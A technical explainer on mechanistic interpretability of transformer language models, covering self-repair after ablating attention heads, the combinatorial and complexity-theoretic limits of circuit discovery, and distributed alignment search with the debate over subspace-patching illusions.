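The word "self-repair" suggests spare parts that respond to damage, but some of the effect needs none. The final normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive:

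Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half the expected 0.5, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

The size of this effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because no other head or MLP came after that head.

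Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to normalisation, but they describe this figure both as a share of self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. These shares can differ widely. For example, if a model repairs half of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair. They also had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and they describe the figure as directional.

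Self-repair can also occur when removing a component stops later components from counteracting it. McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the remaining 0.7x counts as self-repair under the formula. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and trace much of it to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP compensated for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

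Ahmad and colleagues interpret the IOI results this way, arguing that the opposition exists in the unablated model and is not a reaction to damage. All seven IOI heads that followed the paper's rule for how responses scale with dose were such counterweights. Backups and counterweights both make the main component's ablation score too small, but the distinction matters to anyone editing a model because a backup is a second source of the right answer, while a counterweight works against it.

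Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain why real backups exist with an "iterative inference" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer corrects a running guess, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest head to do it also writes a signal that suppresses the others. They found supporting evidence in GPT-2 medium, where one head's direct effect shrank when they fed its own output back into its input. They also note that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, which counts against the hypothesis.

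### Later measurements

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports backups and counterweights acting together. In its main example, the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt. The net contribution of backup heads rose, while copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that other heads have copied, weakened until almost none of their suppression was left.

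Another test removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input of selected later heads. The backup heads then barely responded, so a missing direct signal cannot explain their reaction to full ablation. The trigger probably passes through other components. The paper also finds repair in Meta's OPT and Llama models, but the experiments removed different amounts of signal from each model, so they don't show which model repairs more.

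The evidence for recent models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models besides GPT-2, including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They removed four induction heads, then ten more heads whose effects had grown after the first removal. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads, which suggests a hidden dependence on them but doesn't measure how much the models repair themselves.

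*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) includes newer models such as Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but it studies recovery from prompts with deleted or misspelt words, which it treats as a separate problem from repair after internal ablation. Its closest result on ablation repair comes from a small attention-only model that Garg and Beck trained on number sequences. When they ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer, the model's accuracy stayed close to normal, averaged over the layers tested. None of these studies measures repair after ablation in a language model from 2026, so claims about current models are mostly extrapolation.

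### Which heads replace the name movers?

The IOI circuit lets researchers measure redundancy between named heads. Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, one by one and in groups. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts was 2.57, and the table shows how much each ablation lowered it.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
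|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups lowered the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers were present and by 1.02 when they had already been removed. Removing random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects, so this is strong evidence that the two groups can replace each other. They do so gradually, as the size of the backups' output grew by 3%, 8% and 15% when one, two and then three name movers were removed. Other components also contribute, because about half of the logit difference remains when all eleven heads are removed.

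Gong and colleagues credit the backups with keeping the loss down to 0.28, but their breakdown of direct contributions suggests that other heads also helped.

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads 1.16. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, far less than the 2.52 the name movers had supplied.

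Some of the remaining compensation probably comes from negative name mover 10.7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its noising effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 once the name movers are patched, a larger change than they report for any backup. If 10.7 suppresses names that other heads have copied, it has less to suppress when those heads stop copying. This would help explain why removing head 9.9 has so little effect, since backups and weaker suppression would each offset part of the lost signal. But the figures for 10.7 come from patching all three name movers, so they don't show how much of this happens when 9.9 alone is removed.

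The same experiments cast doubt on whether some of the heads called "backups" are backups. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, so they look best suited to replace them. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the name movers changed the noising effect of three of those four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) by at most 0.02, so these three showed no sign of replacing the name movers. The effect did increase for other backups, from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2, from −0.36 to +0.24 for head 11.2, by 0.10 for head 10.6 and by 0.07 for head 11.9.

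Part of the disagreement comes from how Wang and colleagues drew up the list. They chose heads whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold after they knocked out the name movers, without requiring that the effect had grown. A head that had contributed just as much before the knockout would therefore also qualify.

A head's direct effect can also grow while its noising effect stays the same. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution grew, and a backup chosen at random outranked another head 97% of the time. Most of the eight backups therefore seem to write more strongly towards the right name. But the noising effect also includes the reactions of later components, so it may not change if these suppress the extra signal.

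The main score used by Gong and colleagues measures the change in the model's whole output distribution. Less than 1% of each backup's effect on this score lay along the logit difference, so a head could become much more important by this score without becoming more important by the one that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. Even by this score, only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight and six in the top twenty, so the group could have a high average while some of its heads gained little importance.

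The type of ablation may contribute too. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, which shrinks the residual stream and amplifies whatever remains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead inserted values from prompts with three unrelated names. Amplification is not the main cause, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth when the normalisation factor was held fixed. The rankings also stayed similar when mean or resampled values replaced the outputs. But those values came from any token position in ordinary IOI prompts, so this check doesn't reproduce the three-name experiment. Testing all eight heads with one type of ablation and both measures would show how much each difference matters.

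The list of eight is probably also incomplete. Gong and colleagues searched, without ablation, for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, including two that were missing from the list, 11.1 and 11.6. As a group, the five became more important when the name movers were removed.

Whether a head shows up as a backup also depends on which other heads have been removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the eight backups ranked slightly worse than chance. A researcher who wants to expose a backup therefore has to know, or guess, which components to remove first.

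## Why testing combinations becomes infeasible

A researcher with no good guess about which components matter could test every group of them, but the number of groups doubles with each component added. This makes exhaustive testing infeasible even for GPT-2 small.

### How a joint effect breaks down

Let E(S) be the fall in the logit difference when every component in a set S gets its corrupted value at once. For a single component, this is the noising effect. For two components:

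E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + xINT(A, B)

The cross-interaction (xINT) is the part of the joint effect that the sum of the single effects doesn't account for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it for the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is 0.216.

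The cross-interaction, xINT, is positive when each component matters more once the other is gone, as in the OR circuit (+1), and negative when each matters less, as in the AND circuit (−1). The signs are reversed for INT.

With three components, the joint effect contains three single effects, three pairwise terms and one term for the trio. In general:

E(S) = sum of the single effects + sum of xINT(T) over every subset T of S with at least two members

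xINT(T) = sum over every subset R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × E(R)

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and E of the empty set is zero. Gong and colleagues derive the same expansion. It is exact for any system, but it has a very large number of terms. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2.2 × 10^43 subsets in all. At a billion runs per second, testing every subset on one prompt would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of any n components needs 2^n runs.

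Testing every pair of components is manageable in a small model, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more components or larger combinations. The 364 heads and MLPs that Khemais searched in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct form about 66,000 pairs and 8 million triples. The 11,008 neurons in the final MLP of Llama-7B form 60.6 million pairs.

### Patching the whole model does less damage than patching the circuit

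The expansion also applies to groups, with each group treated as one large component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, then patched each group with values from the three-name prompts.

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

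The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, so patching everything does less damage than patching the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads help the model find the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is patched. Patching them as well therefore raises the logit difference by 1.08.

Large interactions can also cancel, leaving a small total. The published noising effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, and their joint effect is 4.75, so the 67 million cross-interactions within the circuit sum to only −0.91. From these totals alone, the heads look nearly additive. But the 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head sum to −3.49, and the eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover sum to +2.62.

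### A threshold that defeats small patches

Suppose 20 of the 144 heads do the same job, and the behaviour survives as long as at least 15 of them are intact. Patching any of the 499 million sets of five or fewer heads then has no effect. Of the 11.1 billion sets of six, 38,760 break the behaviour, or about one in 287,000.

The researcher also could not measure only the low-order interactions and assume that the rest are small. If we score the behaviour as 1 when present and 0 when absent, every term up to the fifth order is zero, but each of the 38,760 sets of six heads has an interaction of +1, and each of the 77,520 sets of seven drawn from the same 20 heads has an interaction of −6.

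This example is hard only for a search that starts with small patches. A researcher could instead patch all 144 heads, which breaks the behaviour, and then restore them one at a time, re-patching any head whose restoration brings the behaviour back. After 144 tests, six of the 20 heads remain patched. To find the other 14, the researcher restores one of the six and patches each of the 138 remaining heads in its place. The behaviour breaks only when the substitute is one of those 14, so the researcher finds all 20 heads in 282 tests.

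The shortcut requires that patching more heads never brings the behaviour back. The IOI circuit violates this condition, since the logit difference is higher with all 144 heads patched than with 26. Real effects are also graded and vary from prompt to prompt, so a search that restores heads one at a time can choose the wrong head early and never correct that choice.

### Small effects without interactions

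Patching also struggles when contributions are small, even if they add up perfectly. Suppose n components contribute equally to a one-logit effect, so that each contributes 1/n. If a component's effect varies between prompts with standard deviation s, its average over N prompts has a standard error of s/√N. For the effect to equal z standard errors, the researcher needs:

N = (z × s × n)²

With z = 3 and s = 0.5, this gives 225 prompts when ten components share the effect and 22,500 when a hundred do. With that many prompts, the estimate would clear the threshold only half the time. Raising that to 90% of the time would take about twice as many prompts.

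The assumed spread is realistic for some heads. The confidence intervals that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report imply standard deviations near 0.5 for induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. But heads with smaller effects often have a smaller spread too, which makes those effects easier to detect than the formula suggests. Head 2.2 has an average effect of 0.059 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so around 33 prompts would put its average three standard errors from zero. Head 10.2 has a similar average, 0.052, but a standard deviation of about 0.39, so it would need around 500 prompts.

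Running many tests also produces false positives. If no component had an effect, a threshold of three standard errors would still produce about 0.4 false positives among 144 tests of single components, 28 among all pairs and 1,300 among all triples. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. The table applies it to an effect of 0.01 logits, with s = 0.5 and a 5% chance of any false positive.

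| Sets tested | Number of sets | Required z | Prompts per set | Total patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 3.58 | 32,000 | 4.6 million |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 4.57 | 52,000 | 540 million |
| Triples | 487,344 | 5.32 | 71,000 | 34 billion |

With the correction, going from single heads to triples only slightly more than doubles the prompts per set. Most of the extra computation comes from the number of sets. Patching all hundred components together would measure their total effect with far less computation, but it wouldn't show which of them contributed.

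### What complexity theory adds

There are too many combinations to test them all, but a more efficient search might not need to. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such a search could exist for networks made only of MLP layers, treating each neuron as a component. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are also relevant to neuron-level searches in language models.

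The table gives the main results for questions about a set of at most k neurons. "Known inputs" means the answer only has to hold for particular inputs, and "all inputs" means it has to hold for every input the network could receive.

| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can such a set reproduce the output with every other neuron removed? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing such a set change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
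| Can patching such a set carry over the output of another input? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does such a set overlap with every circuit that is sufficient alone? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A proposed answer is still quick to check. The hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are believed to be harder still, because checking a proposed circuit would mean considering every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues use this gap in difficulty to explain why a circuit can pass every test on a dataset and still fail on other inputs.

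Accepting a nearly optimal answer doesn't help in general. For the first four questions, it has been proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any percentage the researcher chooses. Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't help either. These proofs rely on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

The problems also stay hard when the network has few layers or the set is small. The number of runs needed to test every set of k components in a network of n grows roughly as n^k. For example, 144 heads yield 11.1 billion sets of six. A method whose running time rises steeply with k but only modestly with n is very unlikely to exist, given these results.

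Some weaker problems are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a known input and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output. The full network reproduces the output and an empty one doesn't, so removing neurons in a fixed order must change the output at some step. A binary search finds such a step, and would take about eight tests for 144 components. The resulting circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the widely used automated search by Conmy and colleagues (2023), which goes through components one at a time and deletes each one if doing so changes little, is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than minimal ones.

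Checking for redundancy is also feasible within a small group, because the number of tests grows steeply with the size of the group but not with the size of the network. Given the right 20 heads in the threshold example, a researcher could confirm with 21,699 tests that no set of up to five breaks the behaviour. Researchers can also easily find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another, since this requires no interventions.

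### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) try to prove properties of the circuits that a search returns. They place the network and the proposed circuit side by side and feed both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a continuous region of inputs. A similar construction covers a whole range of values for the patched components.

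Their paper distinguishes several meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, where XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ. The network outputs the XOR of all six values, which equals x₂ because the repeated values cancel.

The first three components form a circuit that also outputs x₂, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing the second and third together leaves the first, which outputs x₂ on its own. A search that tests only single deletions would therefore stop at three components when one is enough. The second and fourth components also output x₂ together, but neither does so alone. That pair passes a stricter test, in which every combination of its components is removed, but it is still larger than the circuit containing only the first component.

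Hadad and colleagues prove that a search by single deletions avoids such traps if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search then returns a circuit with no smaller faithful circuit inside it, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere. The usual IOI measure isn't monotonic. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit has a smaller gap than their full circuit, so with a cutoff between the two gaps, the smaller circuit would count as faithful and the larger one wouldn't.

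Faithfulness is monotonic under the conditions given in the proof. One condition is that the network could reach any state that mixes activations from different inputs. Real networks probably rarely meet this condition exactly, because earlier activations determine later ones.

To find the smallest circuit, the paper uses blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Under monotonic faithfulness, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the threshold example, any six of the 20 heads form a blocking set, so the smallest circuit contains 15. But the paper's search covered only blocking sets of up to three components, so it would find none in that example.

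Finding circuits with these guarantees takes much longer. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, an ordinary search took 0.23 seconds on average and found circuits of about 16 filters, the components of an image network. Only 46.5% of these circuits held up throughout the surrounding region of inputs. The verified search took almost 50 minutes and found circuits of about 19 filters, all of which held up. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

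### Are trained models hard cases?

A hardness result means that no efficient method works on every possible network, but it doesn't show that networks trained on real data are among the difficult ones. Programs that solve satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem, work reasonably well on many practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest adapting them to circuit discovery.

Researchers would need far fewer tests if heads interacted only in pairs or within small groups. If no interaction in GPT-2 small involved more than two heads, 144 tests of single heads and 10,296 tests of pairs would be enough to predict the result of every patch. If the heads formed 12 independent groups of 12, 49,152 tests would be enough. Sparsity, meaning that few components matter, reduces the number of combinations only once a researcher knows which components those are. In the threshold example, only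 20 heads matter, but no small patch reveals which ones.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much known structure can help with the related problem of deciding which parts of its input a system can ignore. Confirming that even one part is unnecessary is coNP-complete in general. But a digit classifier built as a decision tree divides its 4.3 billion possible inputs into regions with one prediction each, so comparing the regions shows which image blocks it needs. The classifier needed only 11 of its 16 blocks on 510 test inputs, but 15 when every possible input was allowed.

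Language models have no such map. The IOI heads fall into groups with distinct roles, but the groups are not independent, because heads from different groups interact measurably in all 44 pairs described above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other models and tasks may lack even this much modularity.

It is also unclear how far interactions extend beyond pairs. Backup head 11.2 has a cross-interaction of 0.008 with name mover 9.9 alone and 0.596 with all three name movers patched together. The larger value could come from head 11.2's pairwise interactions with the other two name movers or from interactions among three or four heads.

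Adolfi and colleagues argue that the evidence so far counts against networks having a structure that makes the search easier, partly because current search methods often give different results and miss the properties they should find. This evidence is suggestive at best, since results can also differ because the methods use different ablations or too few prompts, or because several circuits fit the same behaviour.

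### Several circuits for one behaviour

The threshold example has 15,504 smallest circuits, since any 15 of the 20 heads form one. In the toy XOR network, the first component alone is a faithful circuit, as are the second and fourth together and the third and fifth together, and these circuits share no components. So even an unlimited search would not always return a single answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that one task can have several circuits that are nearly equally faithful but share few connections, and argues that this is normal in large models. The argument is based on counting. Suppose 40 components each contribute between 0 and 1 to an output. They form 1.1 trillion subsets, whose sums all lie between 0 and 40. Dividing that range into 40,000 steps of 0.001 puts an average of 27 million subsets in each step. If the model's answer also scores well above the alternatives,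 such small differences don't change the prediction.

A proof of this kind shows that alternative circuits exist, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. Many of these circuits may match the output only because unrelated contributions add up to the right total by chance. Faithfulness alone can't distinguish such circuits from real redundancy, because it measures what a circuit does after everything else has been ablated.

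Small networks provide more direct evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work by researchers who enumerated every valid explanation of small MLPs trained on logical functions. They found multiple circuits with no errors, and multiple interpretations of the same circuit. The paper also cites models that run several algorithms in parallel for one task. More than one circuit can be correct in such models.

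*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends exhaustive testing to pretrained language models from three families. This is feasible because it tests only subsets of a specific group of neurons, not of the whole network. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of alternatives probably depends on the ablation method as well as the model.

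The choice of prompts also matters. Simas describes a case in which two inputs always have the same value, so either one is enough to determine the response. Only cases in which the inputs differ can show whether both are needed. Similarly, components that always act together on a narrow set of prompts would be interchangeable, and more varied prompts could separate them.

But broadening the prompts can also group different mechanisms under one task name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI prompts with different numbers of people, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In all three models, there were some IOI pairs where each variant's circuit failed on the other variant. "The IOI circuit" may be the circuit for only one style of prompt. *Certified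 Circuits* (2026) notes that even paraphrasing the prompts can change the result considerably, and offers guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the examples change.

A stable circuit isn't necessarily specific to its task, however. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. Using whole heads and MLPs reduces the number of combinations to test, but it may identify components that the model needs for almost everything.

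## Patching subspaces and learned features instead of whole components

Heads, MLPs and neurons are convenient units to patch because the architecture defines them. But a trained model may represent a piece of information as a pattern across many neurons, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Patching one neuron changes only part of the pattern, while patching a whole layer changes all the other patterns too. If the pattern corresponds to a direction in activation space, a researcher can patch that direction and replace that information across all the neurons at once, without testing combinations of neurons.

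### Project, replace, add back

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define a patch along one direction v, a vector of length 1. An activation's projection p is its extent along v. To copy information from prompt A into a run on prompt B, the researcher computes both projections and adds the difference back along v:

patched activation = activation on B + (p(A) − p(B)) × v

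For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose two neurons have the values (5, 0) on A and (0, 5) on B. The projections onto v are 3 and 4, so the patch subtracts v from B's activation and gives (−0.6, 4.2). Its projection is now 3, as on A, and the part perpendicular to v is unchanged. Patching a subspace with several dimensions takes one such step for each direction in a perpendicular set that spans it. If the subspace is the whole activation space, this becomes ordinary activation patching.

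### Distributed alignment search

Researchers often look for v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from a hypothesised algorithm with named variables. For IOI, one variable could record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. As Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a rotation of its activations. For one variable, the procedure is:

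1. choose a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k;
2. take two prompts and work out from the algorithm what the answer to one would be if the variable had its value from the other;
3. rotate both activations, swap k of the rotated coordinates, rotate back and let the model finish;
4. adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the model gives the predicted answer more often.

The share of patches that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns k.

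Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 small with pairs of IOI prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Patching a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer this way in 74.8% of cases, while patching all 768 dimensions did so in 54.8%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, used the same variable in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) to study how widely the computation is spread across heads. They trained a direction on each head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored under 20%, while the output of the whole attention block scored about 48%. They conclude that many heads carry the position signal jointly. However, this accuracy counts only patches that change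 the answer. The logit difference starts at about 3.5, so a head could lower it by 1 on every prompt and still score zero.

### A direction that works but isn't used

A patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The output always equals x, which reaches it only through h₃. They call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with x but has no effect on the output, and they call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

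The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines h₁ and h₂. The projections onto it are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The two inputs differ by 4 in the disconnected value, h₁. The patch adds half of that difference to the dormant value, h₂, whose weight of 2 then adds the missing 4 to the output. Patching h₁ and h₂ in full gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the network uses nothing that these two values carry.

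An MLP in GPT-2 small has ample room for such combinations. Its 3,072 hidden neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP in IOI, but DAS found a direction there that appeared to carry the position signal. The table compares this direction with the one in the residual stream. A fall of 100% in the logit difference removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it.

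| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Makelov and colleagues expect this illusion wherever an unused MLP sits between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The MLP reads from the stream, so some disconnected direction in its hidden neurons will probably vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so some other direction in the hidden neurons can reproduce the signal. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing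 the MLP's weights with random numbers.

They found the same pattern in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model give the wrong city for a landmark, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that, in many layers, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts is nearly equivalent to this kind of patch. This would explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

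### The reply and the checks

Wu and colleagues accept most of these observations but object to the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary inputs produce variation in disconnected dimensions, so a genuine representation may extend into them. A test that removes the disconnected part could therefore reject a genuine representation.

They try to show this with h₃ in the small network. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the part of h₃ along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to fail the test. But it fails only because the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, it gives 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse. The illusory direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output also lies along (0, 2, 1). The small network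 therefore can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in the MLP, where up to 768 dimensions affect the output.

Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that a fall in the logit difference can be trivial. Reducing the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. But in IOI the usual starting difference corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would change the answer.

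Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to return that answer. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The remaining disagreement is about which units are meaningful. The layer 8 MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel until one of them is patched. In the small network, rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge both points, but answer that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that exact cancellation in every intervening MLP is implausible. The random-weights result supports them, since a randomised MLP has no learned subspaces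 to cancel.

Several checks distinguish the two directions in GPT-2 small:

- Patching the whole component has almost no effect in the MLP but a large effect in the residual stream.
- Removing the part that later components cannot read eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect and little of the other's.
- On ordinary prompts, the connected part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders much less well than the disconnected part does. The residual stream direction separates them clearly.
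- The residual stream direction closely matches the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity is 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would give about 0.03.

These checks are easiest to apply when a researcher already knows the circuit. Every part of the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues had to use the three name movers to represent everything downstream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that token position can bypass the patch.

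### Too many directions to search

In a high-dimensional space, a search can find a direction that fits almost anything. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and its activations on 1,000 training prompts are linearly independent, there is a direction whose dot products with those activations equal any values we choose. Testing on new prompts will reveal a direction that fits only by accident, but not the MLP illusion, which also worked on new prompts because the disconnected activity varies with the names.

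More flexible searches make the problem worse. DAS rotates activations, which is a linear operation, but the underlying theory also allows nonlinear maps between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights. They also matched the IOI algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

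Sutter and colleagues say this problem does not arise if the maps must be linear. Requiring linear maps rules out the universal result, but the direction in the randomised MLP shows that a linear search can still find a path the trained model doesn't use.

### Patched activations that no prompt produces

The successful MLP patch works by giving a dormant direction a value it doesn't take on ordinary prompts. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often interventions produce such activations. Suppose a model's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the patched coordinates always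 keeps the result inside. The distance can grow with more dimensions, and taking each of 100 coordinates from a different point on a sphere of radius r could put the result 10r from the centre.

Grant and colleagues then tested three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between sets of natural activations. They tested only a few models and tasks, and they stress that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method's conclusions.

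They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about. Examples include a change in a disconnected direction and a change in the size of a value when later layers respond only to its sign.

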